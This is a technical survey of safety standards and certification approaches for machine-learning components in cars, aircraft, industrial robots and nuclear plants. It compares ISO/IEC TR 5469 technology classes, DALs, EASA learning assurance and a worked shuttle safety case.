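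ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in and around safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, as an emergency stop does. It grades the AI by whether existing safety standards work for that kind of technology and by what the AI does in the system. Manufacturers do not have to follow the report's advice.

### Technology classes and usage levels

The technology classes concern the methods available to engineers:

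- AI belongs in Class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508.
- It belongs in Class II if those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- It belongs in Class III if the existing standards do not work and nobody knows of additional methods that would make up for this.

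The class depends largely on whether engineers can understand the model's parameters. A simple formula whose coefficients they set by hand belongs in Class I. A model with learned parameters can also belong there if engineers can analyse and verify those parameters after training. Often they cannot, especially for neural networks, and the model then belongs in Class II or III.

A single component can contain parts that belong to different classes. The software libraries that do a network's arithmetic are ordinary code, so engineers can treat them as Class I even if the trained model is Class II or III. A supplier who advertises AI software developed to IEC 61508 may therefore be referring only to the libraries.

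The usage levels run from A to D. The table combines them with the classes.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | An appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, as in some diagnostics | Existing standards | An appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
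| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | An appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, for a function that cannot | Existing standards | An appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | An appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
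| D | Outside the safety function and prevented from affecting it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the AI must have finished learning before it enters service. It may continue to learn in use only at level D.

The first five rows differ only in the role, so the usage level makes no visible difference until level D. The level is meant to affect which "appropriate set of requirements" engineers choose for Class II, but they have to work out that set themselves from existing standards and a review of the research literature. ISO and IEC present the scheme as an example. The scheme may help a team see that a component needs extra work, but it doesn't specify how much.

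### Three components in the table

A small verified network could belong in Class I. Suppose a network estimates the temperature inside a motor from the current, the speed and the surrounding air temperature, and switches the motor off when the estimate gets too high. It makes a safety decision automatically, so its usage level is A1. If engineers prove that its estimate stays within two degrees of a validated physical model for every possible input, they have a good argument for Class I. The ACAS Xu networks are harder to place because Katz and colleagues proved only selected properties of them. The networks probably belong in Class II unless somebody compares them with the original lookup table over the whole range of inputs.

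ISO and IEC give a worked example of a detector that stops a machine when a person gets too close. Cameras on a robot that carries materials around a warehouse send images to a neural network, which estimates how far away everything is. Conventional software turns the result into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so. The network is at level A1, and ISO and IEC put it in Class II. Its job is easier to specify than a pedestrian detector's because it only has to estimate distance, not recognise people.

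To justify Class II, engineers divide the AI's work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from them, and producing outputs. They list the properties they want at each stage, find methods for achieving each property, and set acceptance criteria. They then combine the criteria into an argument, which can be an assurance case.

The robot's network needs to be verifiable. The engineers have to define the correct output for a given input and decide which range of inputs to test. They measure performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set, and relate the results to existing standards for safety sensors. They also decide beforehand how much testing is enough.

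This procedure is sensible, but engineers can find a method for every property and still not know how often the network fails. ISO and IEC's other worked example, a network that processes a car's camera images, is also at level A1 and in Class II. One of its desired properties is "specifiability", which here concerns how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. The listed methods are manual selection of the data and active learning, in which developers choose the images that should teach the network most. Two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random 10 per cent again. This should improve the data, but it does not specify what a pedestrian looks like or establish an upper limit on the failure rate. The network is still unassured on the strict reading of Bloomfield and Rushby's labels.

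An annex of TR 5469 describes three levels of work, with more demanding requirements calling for more work. For data coverage, the lowest level requires some examples of each major risk factor. The middle level requires, in principle, every pair of relevant conditions to occur together in the data, and the highest may require every group of three. In the AMLAS example about road signs, covering every pair of conditions takes at least 344 of the 16,856 combinations, and covering every group of three takes at least 2,408. The annex does not match these levels to SILs, so engineers must decide which one a SIL 2 function needs.

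The third component is an AI tool used only in design, such as a language model that writes code for the robot's stop function. Its usage level is B1, because the function it helps to develop will make decisions automatically. Its class is less obvious. Nobody can analyse the language model well enough for Class I, but engineers can review and test its code as they would a colleague's, which is a good argument for Class II. Class III seems too strict, because the table would then offer no suitable methods even if engineers checked every line the tool produced.

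### Guards and level D

Level C includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The learned autopilot in the geofenced aircraft is an example, because the guard has to turn the aircraft back more often if the autopilot is worse. If an assessor puts the autopilot in Class III, the table has no suitable methods for it, even though Bloomfield and Rushby would call the same aircraft assuredly guarded.

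Engineers could try to resolve this by moving the autopilot to level D, which requires it to be segregated and controlled enough to have no impact on the safety function. The guard would need its own sensors and computer, and something would have to stop the autopilot from flying faster than the guard can handle. Engineers would also have to assume in the safety case that the autopilot heads for the boundary on every flight, so its actual quality would not affect the claim. ISO and IEC do not discuss this case, but the argument seems consistent with their definition of level D. This approach would also let developers keep retraining the autopilot, as ASTM's standard does.

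A human supervisor is a less reliable safeguard. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road. The driver cannot see why the autonomous system is driving so carefully and takes over, which makes the situation more dangerous.

### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are replacing this advice with a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. They first planned a single document, but closed that project on 6 May 2024 and split the work into three parts under the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples.

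All three parts still appear to be drafts in October 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. *AI-based Tooling*, workshop slides from the ELISA project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed 22440 as a draft in June. TR 5469 therefore remains the current document.

According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, the scope of Part 1 includes requirements on the properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures of AI systems. These requirements will apply to AI inside a safety function, to conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and to AI tools used in design. Engineers will have to use them together with the existing functional safety standards. For Class II, Part 1 should replace at least part of the requirements that each team now has to compile for itself. ELISA's slides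 also mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which would help with the code-writing language model.

The group writing TS 22440 includes experts from both the AI and the functional safety committees. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs and works on these rules, gives a view from the safety side in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He complains that people put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and he would like AI developers to manage their requirements and versions and prove that their concept is valid. He also expects that engineers who today have to defend using AI may one day have to defend not using it, if it could have prevented an accident.

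### IEC 61508 and its new edition

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, dates from 2010. Its table of software architecture techniques lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a rating of "not recommended" at SILs 2 to 4. A team may still use the technique at those levels if it can justify the choice to its assessor.

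This row concerns AI that predicts or corrects faults in a running system, although people sometimes read it as the standard's position on machine learning in general. It does not address neural networks that detect people. The harder obstacle for those networks is the rest of the standard, which calls for a written specification that engineers trace through design, code and tests. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that the row is under review for future editions.

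The draft third edition instead uses the technology classes to define its scope. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the page on the draft of Part 1 from BSI, the British standards body, the new edition will apply to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The draft scope of Part 1 does not include Class III software. The equivalent item on BSI's page for Part 3 mentions all three classes, but its wording is too garbled to be relied on as permission to use Class III.

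This would let developers of Class II software follow a defined route through the standard instead of having to justify departing from it. But the route depends on TS 22440, so if IEC published the new edition of IEC 61508 first, it would cover Class II software without the requirements that go with it.

IEC put a draft of the new Part 3 to a vote between February and May 2025. The 61508 Association, an industry group that helps revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the new edition's expected publication date in *Standards Development*. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

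Two notes in the draft of Part 1 should prevent some exaggerated claims. The first allows the SIL concept to be applied to hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. A chip maker could therefore correctly advertise a SIL 3 processor for neural networks, but the rating would not cover the networks running on it. Under the second note, the standard provides no final SIL for only part of a safety function. For example, the warehouse robot's stop function can have a SIL, but not its depth network alone.

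### ISO/PAS 8800 for cars

ISO published a separate specification for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It extends two existing standards because a learned component can cause an accident with or without a fault.

Suppose a car fails to brake for a person in a wheelchair. If a damaged memory chip has changed some of the network's weights, the car has malfunctioned, and ISO 26262 applies. If the chip and the program work as intended, but the network misses the person because its training images contained too few wheelchairs, engineers call the problem a functional insufficiency. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such problems, which include many of the worst in learned perception.

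ASILs apply to malfunctions. Carmakers assign them through a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to the other standards. That analysis can give a learned detector safety requirements with an ASIL, which determines how rigorously engineers must guard against malfunctions. Meeting the ASIL does not show that the detector recognises wheelchairs. To address the risk of missed detections, ISO 21448 requires the carmaker to decide what remaining risk is acceptable and to provide evidence that the car meets that criterion.

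ISO/PAS 8800 applies once engineers have assigned vehicle safety requirements to the AI system. They refine these into AI safety requirements, which define the inputs the AI must handle, limit particular kinds of wrong output, and set measures and thresholds for testing. For example, they might turn "detect pedestrians in time to stop" into a maximum number of consecutive frames in which the detector may miss a pedestrian, and specify that pedestrians include wheelchair users.

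Data sets have their own life cycle. Engineers analyse how faults in a data set could cause harm and write requirements for it. They then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. In the wheelchair example, engineers should identify the missing images as a hazard before training starts, and specify in the requirements how many are needed and what conditions they should cover.

In the August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, the safety work comes together in an assurance argument for the particular project. According to the introduction, uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast that ISO does not think detailed requirements could guarantee an acceptably low risk everywhere. Developers must also re-evaluate the argument periodically once the cars are on the road, and address validation and approval again after retraining.

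ISO/PAS 8800 does not grade learned components. ISO deliberately chose not to use the classes and usage levels of TR 5469, though the draft explains how they correspond to the specification. For example, AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient belongs in Class I, and the specification is relevant to usage levels A1, A2 and C. Without grades, two carmakers can follow the same specification and reach very different levels of confidence in their detectors. An assessor has to read both carmakers' arguments to find out whose confidence is better supported.

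### UL 4600

UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in the United States in 2020, relies even more on the safety case. It covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. Philip Koopman, the critic of bootstrapping, was its principal author. The developer must write a safety case for the complete product, and someone independent must assess it. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular design or test, or set an acceptable accident rate.

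The standard contains long lists of topics to consider, including machine learning, and of common mistakes to avoid. The developer must address some topics but may explain why others do not apply. The lists should help an assessor notice if a developer forgot to consider wheelchair users or emergency vehicles.

UL 4600 also requires measurements during operation that can show when a claim in the safety case is wrong. If the case claims that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100, for example, the developer could compare its output with recordings from other sensors and investigate if it misses more than that. This makes a modest claim about a learned component more credible, because the developer has to keep checking it. But like ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 does not grade the component, and a complete safety case can still contain a weak argument.

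### Classes and labels compared

TR 5469 is therefore the only one of these documents with grades that resemble Bloomfield and Rushby's labels. The class and label definitions do not refer to each other, so all the correspondences in the table are inferences.

| Grade in TR 5469 | Nearest label (inferred) | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Assured, once engineers have done the work | A Class I component that nobody has checked is still unassured |
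| Class II | Unassured at first, perhaps weakly assured with good evidence | The class requires suitable methods, but no stated failure rate |
| Class III | Unassurable because of opacity | The class concerns available methods, while the label concerns a property that nobody can guarantee |
| Level D, any class | An unassured component in a system that may be assured | Level D describes the component's isolation and does not show that the guard works |

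A component can be unassurable without being in Class III, and vice versa. For example, a conventional action guard that relies on unassured perception is unassurable, but TR 5469 would classify only the perception network, because the guard itself contains no AI.

Conversely, a Class III component can have good test results. Suppose a learned detector has passed the 3,000 valid tests needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻³ per demand. An assessor might accept this modest claim, and "unassurable" would then be too strong a word for the detector at that failure rate. The detector could still be in Class III if no known method would give it the other properties a safety function needs.

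The difference probably matters most in practice for Class II. A manufacturer may truthfully report that its pedestrian detector is Class II and that it has applied every additional method on its list. Bloomfield and Rushby would still want to know how often the detector fails, which an engineer cannot derive from the class.

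## Standards that grade by the consequences of failure

Aviation engineers grade a component by the harm its failure could do, whatever technology it contains. They begin with a functional hazard assessment, listing the ways a function could go wrong and judging how severe the effects would be. The worst effect determines the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how much evidence the developers must produce.

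*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a paper from Airbus Defence and Space, applies this procedure to a hypothetical neural network used in aerial refuelling. A tanker aircraft refuels a fighter through a boom, and the network locates the fighter in images from the tanker's cameras. The paper's safety assessment assigns the network DAL D and requires that its mistakes have no worse than minor effects. Better training alone cannot satisfy this requirement, because the requirement limits how severe mistakes can be, not how often they happen. If the network reports the fighter in the wrong place, something else in the refuelling system has to keep the boom from doing damage.

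Much of the usual evidence for a DAL loses its meaning when the component is learned. Developers of conventional software trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, which they cannot do with a network's weights. They also measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code may hide faults. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all its artificial neurons to some degree. They also compare how European and American regulators are trying to make up for the missing evidence.

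### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to provide "learning assurance". They must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. They must also show that the component is robust and generalises, meaning it performs well on data it has not seen before.

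Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. On the way down, they break the requirements into smaller ones until they can write the program. On the way up, they check each part against the matching requirements, and finally the whole system. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, extended this to a W in a joint project that ended in 2020. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe the extra steps in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the report on a second joint project:

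1. Developers collect, label and process the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
2. They choose the measures of performance, the candidate networks, and the software and hardware for training.
3. They train the candidates and use the validation data to select the best one.
4. They evaluate the selected network on the test data and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
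5. They convert the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
6. They check the speed, memory use and accuracy of the converted network.
7. They verify independently that they used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.

The first V of the W ends with a trained network that has passed its tests on a development computer. The second V covers the conversion and the return to ordinary system testing. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after the conversion, so the accuracy measured in step 4 does not automatically apply to the aircraft.

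In the refuelling example, de Cacqueray and colleagues turn the requirements into precise rules for the data. The network must recognise two types of fighter, the F-15 and the F-16. In most of the data sets, 30 per cent of the images contain only F-15s, 30 per cent only F-16s, 30 per cent both, and 10 per cent neither. Four combinations of weather and time of day each supply a quarter of the images. Some images come from a simulator because there are too few real ones.

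These rules ensure that every condition is included, but the fixed proportions may not match real missions, so the test result is not a failure rate for actual use. Engineers also cannot convert the network's performance requirement directly into failures per hour, because it is a minimum average precision, a score for finding aircraft and outlining them accurately.

After the aircraft enters service, conditions can drift from those in the data. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a South African review, concludes that practical guidance for this phase is still vague or leaves the details to developers and operators.

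### Severity and authority

EASA also grades learned systems on a second scale, based on the relation between the AI and the people using it. EASA (2026) described the scale's four levels in a paper for a September conference, and the table adds an example of each from aerial refuelling.

| AI level | Relation to people | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers or analyses information without direct contact with users or any link to decisions | It sorts camera recordings after the flight |
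| 1 | The AI helps people to get information, analyse it or decide | It marks the fighter on the operator's screen |
| 2 | The AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | It steers the boom while the operator watches |
| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention | It refuels the fighter with nobody watching |

The AI level is separate from the DAL. An advisory system can still contribute to a catastrophe if pilots have no time to check its advice, and a fully automatic system may control something trivial. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it classifies AI systems by their authority and uses safety impact as a further criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements.

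The network that finds the fighter would therefore need different evidence in different roles, even if it stayed at DAL D. At Level 1, the developers would have to show that the operator can understand the markings on the screen and recognise a wrong one. At Level 2, they would also have to show that the operator notices when the boom is going off course and can take over in time. EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

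According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must also treat the network with the full rigour of its assigned level, even though it is a small part of a larger system.

### Proposed rules and a ceiling at DAL C

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications whose learned parts contain no DAL A or B items. These applications must also use supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that finishes before the system enters service. ADIMA, the component that identifies devices on an aircraft, could therefore qualify for cabin lighting, where it needs DAL D, but not for emergency lighting, where it needs DAL A.

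EASA made its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It consists of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and includes unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems may be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation.

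The specifications are generic, and a second proposal has to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned this second proposal for 2026. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but does not list any adopted rules.

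EASA also publishes concept papers, which give developers guidance before binding rules exist. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules) and Level 3. The consultation closed on 12 August.

Until the rules are complete, EASA uses special conditions for individual applications. The UK CAA also uses special conditions. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* explains that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

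### ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators usually accept an industry standard as a way to comply with their rules, as they do with DO-178C for software. The equivalent for machine learning will be ED-324/ARP6983. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on it since 2019.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first issue will cover only supervised learning that ends before deployment, and only up to DAL C or the equivalent levels in air traffic management. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. At the levels it covers, the severity of failure determines which objectives developers must meet and which documents they must produce. Human factors and information security are outside the scope. Bezzecchi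 and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for DAL A or B.

The committee introduces a new unit, the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need. In the refuelling example, it comprises the program that resizes the camera image, the network, and the program that maps the network's output back onto the original image. Grouping them is sensible because a correct network with a faulty resizing program would still give the wrong position for the fighter. The standard's new steps apply to this unit, while the existing standards still apply to the aircraft system above it and to the ordinary software and hardware below it.

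The presentation states that a deployed model is software and therefore either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A network that wrongly locates one fighter in 100 can meet its threshold and count as correct, although it will certainly make mistakes. "Correct" then means something weaker than it does for a conventional program, where a known wrong answer is a fault.

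The standard, ED-324, is late. A first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the committee's European half, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning, should follow by the end of June 2027. The delay affects EASA, which was already concerned that the standard might not be ready in time to support its rules.

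### The FAA's individual cases

The FAA is starting with individual applications and plans to write general guidance later. Developers work within the existing certification process, and the FAA addresses each new problem in an "issue paper" for that project. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. The FAA plans to approve learned AI in low-criticality functions first.

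An early case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. Collins chose this function because a bad recommendation has only minor effects and the pilot makes the decision, so DAL D was sufficient. The company described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. It then agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the existing requirements, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The network still had to meet all the normal requirements for DAL D.

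This is a useful precedent, but probably an easy case, because the older algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test, as the lookup table does for ACAS Xu. A network that interprets camera images has no such reference. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account.

The FAA objects that the ED-324 draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the network that actually flies. In meetings with industry, it listed the characteristics for which it expects developers to set requirements and provide evidence:

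- how closely the network's outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- how the network behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- the statistically expected error in use
- a quantitative level of confidence in the output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

EASA also requires performance tests, so the difference is in emphasis. But a developer who specifies an expected error and a level of confidence has two of the things that Bloomfield and Rushby's labels require. The FAA's list still gives no maximum error for each DAL.

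### Generalisation guarantees and required rates

One of EASA's objectives for learning assurance calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how much worse a network may do in use than in development. For a network tested on n independent examples that it did not see in training, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives with 95 per cent confidence

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

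With 10,000 test images, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, and with a million it is 0.12. To reduce it to 10⁻⁵, the figure used in the hourly limit for DAL C, developers would need 15 billion images. Other formulas give tighter bounds when mistakes are rare, such as the 3/n rule when there are none. But no formula of this kind can guarantee an error rate below the measured one. If a network gets 5 per cent of its test images wrong, developers cannot guarantee a rate of 10⁻³ per image, however many images they add.

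Bounds that rely on the training data are weaker. A rough classical version limits the error rate to a sum whose last term is √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures the network's complexity and is often at least as large as the number of weights. If d equals the number of weights, a network with two million weights and 100,000 training images has a last term of about 4.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

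EASA commissioned a two-year project on such questions from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues summarise the results in *MLEAP*. They warn that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so they tend to favour networks that do worse on new data. They also tested tools for checking whether a data set is complete and representative, and identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties. No tool could isolate even a few of these factors. They found most of the methods useful, but all of them required careful expert analysis.

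The project's performance targets are also far from the failure rates that aviation attaches to its levels. For a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, the target was a word error rate of 10 per cent. If mistakes were independent, 65 per cent of ten-word instructions would contain at least one. For a system that finds damage in photographs of aircraft, the target was 95 per cent accuracy. These rates are per word and per inspection, so they are not directly comparable with DAL D's 10⁻³ per flight hour. But a controller speaks far more than ten words an hour, so the transcription system could meet such a limit only if nearly all its mistakes were harmless or somebody caught them. In the third example, ACAS Xu, the aim was for a network to reproduce the lookup tables completely.

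Every such guarantee also assumes that the inputs in service resemble those in the tests. Cima and colleagues call checking this during operation an essential prerequisite. In their example, a camera system that detects other aircraft, they combine the network with a monitor for unusual inputs and a tracker that works from one image to the next. The system's failure rate then depends on how well the monitor and tracker work, so engineers have to assure those too.

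### Nuclear regulation in Britain

Under UK nuclear regulation, the operator of a plant has to demonstrate that risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the case. Developers are not given a level with a list of objectives to meet. In March 2026, the safety consultancy Adelard completed a report for ONR on whether AI can fit into an operator's case.

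Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) sets a qualitative limit on reliability claims. Adelard considers it currently infeasible for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software, because nobody can fully define the expected behaviour and testing has limits. It regards these obstacles as effectively insurmountable with available technology for all but the simplest applications. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's opacity argument.

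Adelard does not rule out AI in plants, since a component with modest reliability may still be justified if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose inspectors miss one crack in 20, and a learned system that examines the same pipes finds half of the cracks they miss. The plant then overlooks one crack in 40. But if the inspectors rely on the system and start missing one crack in ten, the plant again overlooks one in 20. Adelard cites a warning from British, Canadian and American regulators about this kind of complacency.

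The rest of the plant therefore has to tolerate the AI's failures. One way to make this easier is to tune the AI so that most of its mistakes are harmless. Adelard's example is facial recognition at an entrance, which developers can bias towards refusing access. This works only where one kind of mistake is safe, which may not be true of a system that adjusts a reactor's cooling.

A human or an automatic monitor can also supervise the system. A human supervisor helps only if he or she can recognise that something is wrong and bring the plant to a safe state in time. Otherwise, Adelard warns, the supervisor may be there mainly to take the blame. An automatic monitor may intervene unnecessarily, because an autonomous system can begin a good plan with steps so unusual that the monitor cannot distinguish them from a failure. Adelard calls for more research on what counts as an AI failure.

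ONR has also discussed four examples from the industry with more than 20 people from ten organisations. It published the findings in May (ONR, 2026) but states that they are not a formal regulatory position, so applicants still have to argue each case individually.

### Process compliance and achieved reliability

Even if a developer meets every objective for a DAL C network once ED-324 is available, the network will be assured in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense only if evidence about its development can justify a claim about its failures.

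Evidence from the development process can support confidence in conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby use such confidence as the starting point for conservative Bayesian inference. Accepting this evidence for a conventional program but ignoring it completely for a neural network would be inconsistent, especially as learning assurance includes tests of the network itself.

A neural network can meet the objectives for its DAL with a known error rate of several per cent, and it lacks the long service record that justifies confidence in conventional software. The same DAL therefore supports a much weaker conclusion about failures for a network than for conventional software.

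The second argument seems stronger for DAL C. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour by testing would take 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year with the network running but its output disconnected, could collect those hours in a year. That is feasible, but the published descriptions of the objectives don't require it.

At DAL D, the gap is small enough to close. The developers of the refuelling network could require it to report the fighter in the wrong place for more than a second at most once in 1,000 hours of refuelling, then test it on 3,000 hours of representative recordings. If it passed, they could justify claiming the failure rate that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance, and the evidence about its development would make the test more credible. Without such a requirement, compliance shows that the developers followed a good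 process and that the network reached its performance threshold.

The ceiling on DALs may protect passengers more than the objectives do. If a network's worst mistake only gives the crew extra work, it matters little that nobody knows exactly how often it fails. This protection depends on the hazard assessment, the stage of development that Bloomfield and Rushby trace the 737 crashes to. It also depends on how people use the system. Collins's altitude function needs only DAL D because a pilot considers each recommendation. If pilots began to accept the recommendations without checking them, that level might be too low even though the network had not changed.

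## Writing the labels into a safety case

A DAL or a technology class doesn't give engineers a failure rate for a learned component, so they have to state and justify one in the safety case. The assurance labels can help them decide how much to claim. The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

A driverless shuttle carries staff around an industrial site where other people walk and work. The operator wants it to hit a person at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour of driving. Dong and colleagues suggest judging such a target by comparison with human performance or with a system that does the job without AI, and then breaking it down into targets for the parts. Three parts of the shuttle count towards the target:

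- The learned driving creates a hazardous situation once in 10 hours. A situation is hazardous if the shuttle would hit a person unless another part intervened.
- A learned safety layer, with different sensors and training data, slows the shuttle or steers it away. It misses one hazardous situation in 100.
- A conventional protective stop, with its own radar and brakes, fails in one of every 10,000 situations that reach it.

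The collision rate is therefore 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Unlike Mobileye's multiplication, this calculation does not assume that the parts fail independently. It uses conditional probabilities:

collision rate = rate of hazardous situations × P(layer misses, given a hazardous situation) × P(stop fails, given that the layer has missed).

The formula is exact, but the last factor is hard to measure. Only one in 100 hazardous situations reaches the stop, and those that do are probably the most unusual.

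### Claims for each label

The table gives a claim that engineers could make about each part of the shuttle. One part is a path checker, a verified action guard that uses the learned driving component's local model.

| Part and label | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop: assured | In the stated conditions, it fails in at most one of every 10,000 situations that reach it | Hazard analysis, verified software, hardware failure data and 30,000 realistic test stops without a failure | A kind of situation that often reaches the stop but was missing from the tests |
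| Safety layer: weakly assured | This version misses at most one in 100 of the hazardous situations that this version of the learned driving creates | A trial that counts the misses, and an explanation of how the two learned parts differ | A weakness that both learned parts share, or a software update |
| Learned driving: unassured | Strict reading: none. Milder reading: it creates at most one hazardous situation in 10 hours | Milder reading only: a trial on the site | Hazardous situations that nobody recorded, or a busier site |
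| Path checker: unassurable | If the local model is accurate, the checker blocks every path that leads to a collision | A proof | A mistake in the proof or in its assumptions about braking |

The safety case gives the path checker no credit, because nobody can vouch for its local model.

One trial could support both claims about the learned parts. Suppose the shuttles drive for 4,000 hours with safety drivers on board. The learned driving creates 330 hazardous situations, and the safety layer handles all of them. With 95 per cent confidence for each figure, the learned driving creates at most 0.09 hazardous situations per hour, and the layer misses at most 0.91 per cent of them.

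Even "once in 10 hours" gives the learned driving some credit. Under the strict reading of "unassured", engineers would have to assume that the shuttle might drive at every person it met. If it met 20 people an hour and only the protective stop received credit, the collision rate could be as high as 20 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 20,000 times the target. The operator would then have to keep people off the route. The milder reading in footnote 19 is more useful here.

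### Safety credit for the weakly assured layer

The next table shows how the result depends on the credit for each part. The last column is for a fleet of ten shuttles that each drive 4,000 hours a year.

| Assumption | Collisions per hour | Expected collisions in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims hold | 10⁻⁷ | One in 250 years |
| The safety layer gets no credit | 10⁻⁵ | One in 2.5 years |
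| The stop fails in one of every 1,000 situations that reach it | 10⁻⁶ | One in 25 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby rely on weakly assured layers only to make the backup guard's interventions rarer. In the shuttle, however, rarer interventions also reduce the collision rate by a factor of 100. Without credit for the layer, the protective stop would have to fail no more than once in a million demands, and showing this by testing alone would take 3 million failure-free tests. The safety case can therefore claim safety credit for a weakly labelled layer, as well as a more comfortable ride.

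If meeting the target depends on credit for the safety layer, the shuttle as a whole is only weakly assured at 10⁻⁷. The claim that it is assured at 10⁻⁵ is stronger, although it still relies on the measured rate for the learned driving.

The number of demands also determines which failure measure applies under IEC 61508. Each protective stop has to act about four times a year with the safety layer, and would have to act 400 times a year without it. Both rates are above once a year, so the stop operates in high-demand mode, and its SIL depends on dangerous failures per hour. The engineers therefore cannot use the figure of one in 10,000 demands to claim SIL 4.

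Hourly figures matter because some failures persist. If the cable to the stop's radar breaks and nobody notices, the stop will fail on every demand until somebody finds the break. If nobody tests the stop, the break will eventually lead to a collision, and the safety layer will only delay it. Such failures would have to be rarer than 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3.

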